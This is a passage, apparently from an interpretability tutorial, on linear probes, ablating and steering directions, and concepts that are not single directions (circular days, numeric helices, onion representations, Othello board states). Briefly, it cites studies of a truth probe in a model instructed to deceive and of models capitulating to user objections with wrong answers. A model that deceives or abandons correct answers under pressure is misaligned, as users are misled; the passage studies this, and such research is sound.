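It is important to predict which way the behaviour will change when a direction is removed. In *Copying Before Suppression*, a linear classifier could detect repetition from the activations. If that information had caused the model to do worse than chance at one stage of its training, removing the direction should have helped, but it made the behaviour worse. Tiwari and colleagues ablated latents that mattered both to a truth probe and to a model instructed to deceive. At one setting, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The ablation didn't make the model more accurate. The model had apparently lost evidence for "True" rather than become honest.

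Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked how good a probe has to be before removal does anything. They studied what happens when a model answers a trivia question correctly and the user then objects. Sometimes the model switches to a wrong answer. The direction was the average activation before such a switch minus the average when the model kept its answer, comparing only cases with the same question. They decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions it hadn't seen, and then removed the direction at every layer in three models:

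| Model | AUROC of the direction | Switches to a wrong answer, before removal | Change, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the best direction had a clear effect, reducing the switches by about a quarter. The direction with an AUROC of 0.632 did better than directions from shuffled labels, so a researcher who required only statistical significance would have reported it as a discovery.

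Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether removing its direction has an effect, but three results from three different models are weak evidence for this. The interval for the smallest model includes −4.8, so the experiment may have missed an effect of that size. Llama's interval excludes such an effect, but Llama differs from the Qwen models in more than its AUROC. For a fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, with an AUROC of 0.720, they predicted no effect but postponed the test to save money.

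### Information that survives removal

If removing a direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, the activation may still contain the concept in another form. In Jiang's example, an activation contains the same yes-or-no value twice, $h=(y, y)$. A probe that reads only the first coordinate predicts $y$ perfectly. Removing its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can predict $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. If the model uses the second coordinate, its behaviour doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use $y$. If it uses the first, its behaviour breaks down, even though the activation still contains $y$.

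Jiang found this redundancy in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. In one model, a probe was 98.7% accurate before its direction was removed, and a new probe trained afterwards was 98.8% accurate. The recommended check is therefore to train a new probe after every removal. If the new probe still works, a null result can't show that the model doesn't need the concept.

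To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang trained a probe, removed its direction, trained another on what was left, and continued until no linear probe beat guessing. Elazar and others had introduced this test, called amnesic probing, in 2021. Removing all these directions reduced two pretrained models' accuracy on the task by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. But the procedure could remove up to 256 directions from activations with 768 dimensions, so some of the drop may have come from losing other information that correlates with the probes' directions. The procedure also leaves any nonlinear form of the information in place.

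For a yes-or-no concept like "is a Pokémon", the difference of means is a better first choice for removal. In Jiang's example, the average activations for yes and no differ by $(1, 1)$, so removing that direction turns both $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$ into $(0, 0)$ and deletes both copies. This matches the earlier result that removing the difference of means leaves nothing for a linear probe to detect. In practice the averages come from a sample, so it is still worth checking with a new probe on names that the researcher didn't use to compute the direction.

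If a researcher removes the direction at only one token and in one layer, the model may still get the information from elsewhere. Attention blocks could bring it in from "Pik" or from an earlier mention of Ash, or a later layer could recompute it from the spelling. The researcher therefore has to remove the direction at every token and in every later layer before concluding that the model doesn't need it.

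### What makes the probe's score rise?

Interventions show what follows from a direction. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced the other half of the story, how the model's own computation produces a high score on it. Their method, concept-targeted attribution, replaces the feed-forward blocks with transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they rewrite a block's output instead of an activation:

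$$\text{output} \approx b + f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + f_3d_3 + \dots$$

If latent $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, and the probe's direction is $\theta$, then the latent contributes $f_i\,(\theta\cdot d_i)$ directly to the probe's score. It can also contribute indirectly by activating latents in later layers. Palit and colleagues traced these paths to the probe's score, whereas earlier methods traced such paths to the score of a possible next word.

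The strength $f_i$ matters as much as the alignment. Tiwari and colleagues ablated 16 latents chosen by how well they aligned with the truth probe, which flipped 6.1% of the model's answers. Choosing latents by both their alignment and how active they were raised this to 17.6%.

The traces showed that some of the latents behind the scores were simple or only loosely related to the concept. Much of a toxicity score in Gemma 2 2B came from two latents in the first layer, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for swear words and slurs. The most informative latent for sentiment fired almost equally on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detected that the text was a review. A leading latent for truth responded to place names. A trace of the Pokémon score would show whether the score came from first-layer latents for "Pik" and "saur" or from a later latent that also responds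 to species with unfamiliar spellings.

Palit and colleagues then ablated the latents that mattered only for the probe, those that mattered only for the next word, and those that mattered for both. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Latents ablated | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truth score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | | 41.9 | |
| Those for the probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
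| Those for the next word only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those for both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the separation looks complete. Palit and colleagues infer that the model represents concepts and produces words by different mechanisms. But they had excluded from the first group every latent that their method linked to the next word, so its small effect on the next word is partly expected. The next word also may not depend on toxicity. For example, after a quotation from a harassment report and the words "The platform", a model might write "removed" whether or not it had detected the quotation's toxicity.

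The results for truth were less clear. The truth score depended mainly on the shared latents, and ablating the probe-only latents changed a quarter of the predicted next words. In Llama 3.2 1B, ablating the probe-only latents didn't lower the truth score.

Tracing the Pokémon direction would require choosing prompts with the same care. If the model uses the direction to complete "Pikachu is a kind of", the latents that contribute to the Pokémon score should overlap a lot with those that contribute to the next-word prediction. The two sets could be entirely separate for "The number of letters in Pikachu is", even if the model uses the direction whenever the question is about Pokémon.

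## Which concepts are not single directions?

A difference of means is always a vector, and a linear probe always has weights, so these methods return a direction even if the model represents the concept in some other way. Researchers have found several concepts that a single direction doesn't capture. Some need more dimensions, and at least one contradicts the idea of linear representation altogether.

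### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent the days of the week, and the months, in order around a circle. A straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days at opposite ends, even though they are as close as Monday and Tuesday.

They first had to define when a feature really needs several dimensions, since any two unrelated features also form a plane when taken together. They call a feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its values so that they split into two parts, $a$ and $b$, in either of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent,

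$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$$

as the latitude and longitude of places might be. Or the feature may be a mixture, whose parts are never active at the same time, such as separate directions for separate breeds of dog. A feature that allows neither split is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other however one turns the axes: if one of them is 1, the other has to be 0.

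Real activations meet such conditions only roughly, so the researchers measured how close each candidate came to meeting them. They found the candidates by grouping sparse autoencoder latents whose directions had high cosine similarities. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many latents, each for a small part of it. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small, the groups for days of the week, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th for irreducibility.

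To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers numbered the days from 0 to 6 and fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the day's number. They then moved Monday's point to, say, Thursday's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that the model couldn't recover "Monday" from it. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a Thursday prompt. When they moved the point to other places in the plane, the answer depended on its angle. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it got only 8 of the 49 prompts right, so having the circle isn't enough to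 do the task.

A linear probe can still recognise a single day using one direction. If Monday is at $(1, 0)$, the score on that direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and lower for the other days. But no single direction represents "one day later". The step from Monday to Tuesday is $(-0.38, 0.78)$. Adding it to Friday, at $(-0.90, -0.43)$, gives $(-1.28, 0.35)$, which is closest in angle to Thursday, a day earlier instead of a day later. The seven steps average to zero over the whole week, so a difference of means would not give a direction for "one day later".

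### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a size, which suits a line, and a last digit, which repeats every ten and suits a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation at a number $a$ between 0 and 99 as

$$h(a)\approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots\right]^\top$$

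with four periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the activations. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and this version has four circles sharing one line. Some properties of a number still have their own direction. With a period of 2, for example, the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones.

To check that the models use this structure, the researchers changed the first number in an addition problem, replaced its activation with the helix's prediction for the original number, and measured how much the original answer's score rose. In GPT-J, it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the original activation itself. Using the nine directions along which the activations varied most instead of the helix raised the score by 6.13, and using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the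 numbers in a random order had no such effect.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add numbers by rotating these circles, the way you add hours on a clock. The helix probably isn't the whole representation, because in three of five other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation. Helices may also appear outside arithmetic. Lee and colleagues list a spiral arrangement of the periodic table in Llama 3 70B.

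### Positions marked by size

Circles and helices show that some features need several dimensions, but they don't contradict the version of the hypothesis that Olah cares about. The days of the week lie in a fixed plane, and other features can add their own vectors to the activation. Engels and colleagues accept this. They call their circles linear in that they lie in a small subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

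In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a feature with no subspace of its own. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store all their memory in a single vector, to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them in order. The smallest networks stored each symbol as a vector that had the same direction at every position, and the vector's length encoded the position.

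A made-up network with two symbols shows how this works. Let Pikachu be $(1, 0)$ and Eevee be $(0, 1)$, and multiply the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence "Pikachu, Eevee, Pikachu" then becomes

$$(1, 0)+(0, 0.1)+(0.01, 0)=(1.01,\ 0.1)$$

The network reads off the largest part, Pikachu, and subtracts it. This leaves $(0.01, 0.1)$, whose largest part is Eevee, and so on. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

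No linear probe can detect whether the second symbol is Eevee. The second coordinate is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11 when it is, and 0, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01 when it isn't. These two sets alternate, so no threshold separates them, and the first coordinate doesn't help because the two coordinates always add up to 1.11. Adding ordinary dimensions wouldn't help either, because the symbol's position isn't represented by a direction.

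Csordás and colleagues tested three explanations by using each to replace symbols in the stored sequence and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. These are the success rates for networks of different sizes:

| What the intervention assumes | 64 dimensions | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
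| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring positions | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A size for each position | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, but it is weaker evidence about language models. The networks that relied on magnitude alone were tiny, and larger ones used separate subspaces. The onion representation also suits a task in which the network needs the symbols strictly in order, whereas a language model has to access many features at once. The researchers suspect that transformers could learn something similar, because transformers also have to fit a great many features into limited space, but the researchers didn't test this.

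### "Black" or "mine"?

Changing a probe's labels can also make an apparent counterexample disappear, as happened with a small GPT model trained on Othello games. The model never saw a board, but *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that a non-linear probe could recover the board position from its activations. Linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the model represented the board non-linearly.

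Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the model and changed the question. They asked whether each square held a stone of the player about to move, a stone of the opponent or nothing:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the worst layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
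| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, so the linear probe for colours had learned almost nothing at its worst layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

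Whether a linear probe succeeds depends on the dataset as well as the label. On Black's turns, "mine" and "black" mean the same thing, so a probe for black stones would succeed if it were trained and tested only on those turns.

Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses the new directions. To change the owner of a stone, they added a vector to the residual stream at every layer and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 for the earlier, more complicated method based on the non-linear probe.

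If researchers can keep redefining a feature until a linear probe works, no result can count against linearity. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a model that computes gravity and has a neuron for the squared distance between two objects. This neuron could be called a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The relabelling in Othello is still convincing because the new labels suit a game in which players take turns, and because the interventions worked.

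Whether something is a Pokémon doesn't change from turn to turn, but related concepts might. In a transcript of a battle between Ash and Misty, a linear probe for "Ash's Pokémon" could fail because the model instead represents "the Pokémon of the trainer whose turn it is".

### Famous and obscure Pokémon

Even when the label is right, whether a model represents something linearly may depend on how often it appeared in the training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined about two dozen factual relations, such as a country's capital. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the subject ("France") to the object ("Paris"), the same kind of map that Sakata and colleagues later used for hierarchies. They then used the map to edit the subject's activation to try to make the model name a different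 object, and recorded how often this worked.

The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, which had saved versions from earlier in training, it didn't matter when the relation reached this number.

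Models can also know facts that they don't represent this way. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo 7B's training data. The model still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the edits worked only 44% of the time.

By analogy, a model might represent an obscure Pokémon less linearly than Pikachu even if it can answer questions about both, but this conjecture goes well beyond the evidence. Merullo and colleagues studied maps between pairs of things, whereas "is a Pokémon" is a category. Their thresholds are also averages over whole relations, so they don't apply to a single species. The model may represent obscure species more linearly than their fame suggests, because people who mention them usually write "Pokémon" nearby. The link between a species and one of its rarer abilities seems more likely to fall below the threshold.

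OLMo's training data is public, so a researcher could count how often each species appears near the word "Pokémon" and compare the counts with the species' scores on the Pokémon direction. The comparison should include only species that the model can describe correctly and whose names have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, obscure species might score low only because the model has learned little about them or because their names are spelled unusually.

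### How one direction can mislead

People write about Pokémon in games, on trading cards and on television, and a model may represent a Pokémon differently in each setting. Suppose the average activations in the three settings are $(2, 0, 0)$, $(0, 2, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$, and other words average $(0, 0, 0)$. With equal numbers of examples from each setting, the difference of means is $(0.67, 0.67, 0.67)$. Pokémon from every setting score 1.15 on average along this direction, so it detects them all. However, using the difference of means as a steering vector moves a word's activation to a point between the three settings, where no real example lies.

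If 90% of the examples come from games and 5% from each of the other settings, the difference of means becomes $(1.8, 0.1, 0.1)$. A Pokémon in a game then scores 1.99 and one on a card scores 0.11. With a threshold of 1, the direction misses every Pokémon on cards and television, but it finds 90% of the Pokémon in a test set with the same mixture. A trained classifier could do better by giving the three coordinates equal weights. It couldn't separate Pokémon from other words if two groups of Pokémon were at $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$ with the other words between them. A researcher can look for such groups by computing a direction for each setting and checking the cosines between the directions.

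Words with several senses cause a different problem. A linear probe can recognise the Pokémon Persian by adding up two clues: the word is sometimes a Pokémon's name, and the text is about Pokémon. But it would get "Between Pokémon battles, the trainer studied Persian" wrong, because both clues are present even though the word means the language. A linear probe can get this sentence right only if earlier layers have already computed which sense applies. The concept may therefore have a direction at layer 15 but not at layer 3.

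The size of a score can also carry a second property that its sign doesn't. In this invented example, positive scores mean "Pokémon", negative scores mean "something else", and a large score of either sign means "famous":

| Name | Score | Pokémon? | Famous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | +3 | yes | yes |
| An obscure Pokémon | +0.5 | yes | no |
| An obscure village | −0.5 | no | no |
| Paris | −3 | no | yes |

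A linear probe on this score identifies Pokémon perfectly but can't separate famous names from obscure ones, because both groups have an average score of zero. Squaring the score solves this, since famous names then score 9 and obscure ones 0.25. Anyone who didn't know that the direction also encodes fame would misread the interventions. Removing the direction would hide which names are Pokémon, but it would also make the model treat every name as obscure. A strong push toward "Pokémon" would make the model treat the village as a famous Pokémon. A small non-linear probe that detects fame where a linear one fails would reveal that the direction encodes both properties.

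### Which steering vectors are unreliable?

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis posted online in February 2026, looked for warning signs of such failures in the activations. Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, where each question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. For each set, Braun computed a steering vector as a difference of means from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering made the desired answer less likely in about a third of all cases, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between sets.

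Two measurements predicted which steering vectors would be reliable. The first was cosine similarity. Subtracting the activations within each pair gives 250 difference vectors, whose average is the steering vector, and steering worked better when the difference vectors had a high cosine similarity with that average. The second was $d'$, the gap between the two groups' average scores along the steering direction, divided by the standard deviation within a group. Steering vectors with a higher $d'$ tended to have larger effects and backfire on fewer questions.

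The lengths of the difference vectors varied by similar proportions in the reliable and unreliable sets, so variation in length does not explain the difference in reliability. A typical difference vector was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most reliable sets and more than four times as long in the least reliable. The steering vector is shorter because differences that point different ways partly cancel when averaged. If all the differences in a set have the same length, these ratios correspond to average cosines with the steering vector of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

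Changing the training prompts didn't make steering reliable. Braun tried seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples. Vectors trained for the same behaviour on different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind were mostly hard to steer with the others.

Braun concludes that unreliable vectors arise when no single direction approximates a behaviour well. The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it. If every pair differed by the same vector of length 1, plus unrelated variation of length 3 at right angles to it, the average cosine would be only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, even though the behaviour had a perfect direction. A low $d'$ is stronger evidence for Braun's explanation, because it means the scores vary a lot along the steering direction itself.

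The thesis also reports that trained classifiers separated the two groups almost completely, even in sets that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence about the model, because the classifiers were tested on their own training data, which had only 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found another warning sign in a model that processes speech, which is that a concept's direction may lie too close to a neighbouring concept's. The study computed a direction for each emotion from recordings of half of its ten speakers and compared these with directions computed from the other half. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, but "angry" and "surprised" had a cosine of 0.60, and steering towards emotions with such close neighbours missed its target. The cosine between the two "sad" directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine between "sad" and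 its nearest neighbour, and steering towards "sad" reached its target. For Pokémon, one could compute the direction from half of the species and check whether it is clearly closer to the direction from the other half than to a direction for Digimon.

### When a straight line is close enough

None of this makes linear methods useless. Braun thinks the strong form of the hypothesis is almost certainly false for transformers, but that directions are often good enough for steering. The mathematical reason is that any smooth function looks straight from close up. If $f$ is some quantity that the model computes from an activation, then near a typical activation $h_0$,

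$$f(h)\approx f(h_0)+\nabla f(h_0)\cdot(h-h_0)$$

and the gradient $\nabla f(h_0)$ acts as the direction. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance from $h_0$. For example, if the years of a century were spread evenly around a circle, a straight line between the two ends of a ten-year arc would miss the arc by at most 8% of the line's length. For a fifty-year arc, it would miss by 50%.

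To defend a Pokémon direction, researchers therefore need only claim that it works well over the inputs they care about, such as English sentences about games, cards and television. They don't have to claim that the model's representation is exactly linear. They do have to name these inputs before running the tests, because the approximation can fail just outside the range they examined. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, the position of numbers along their main direction of variation changes almost linearly from 0 to 99 but jumps sharply at 100.

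Several results on the chosen inputs would count against this defence. A non-linear probe might recognise unseen species much better than a linear one. The directions computed from games and from cards might differ more than directions computed from two samples of the same setting. Steering might make some names more Pokémon-like and others less so, which an average effect would hide. If the direction failed for cards, the researchers could drop cards from the chosen inputs, but they would have to test the narrower claim on new sentences.
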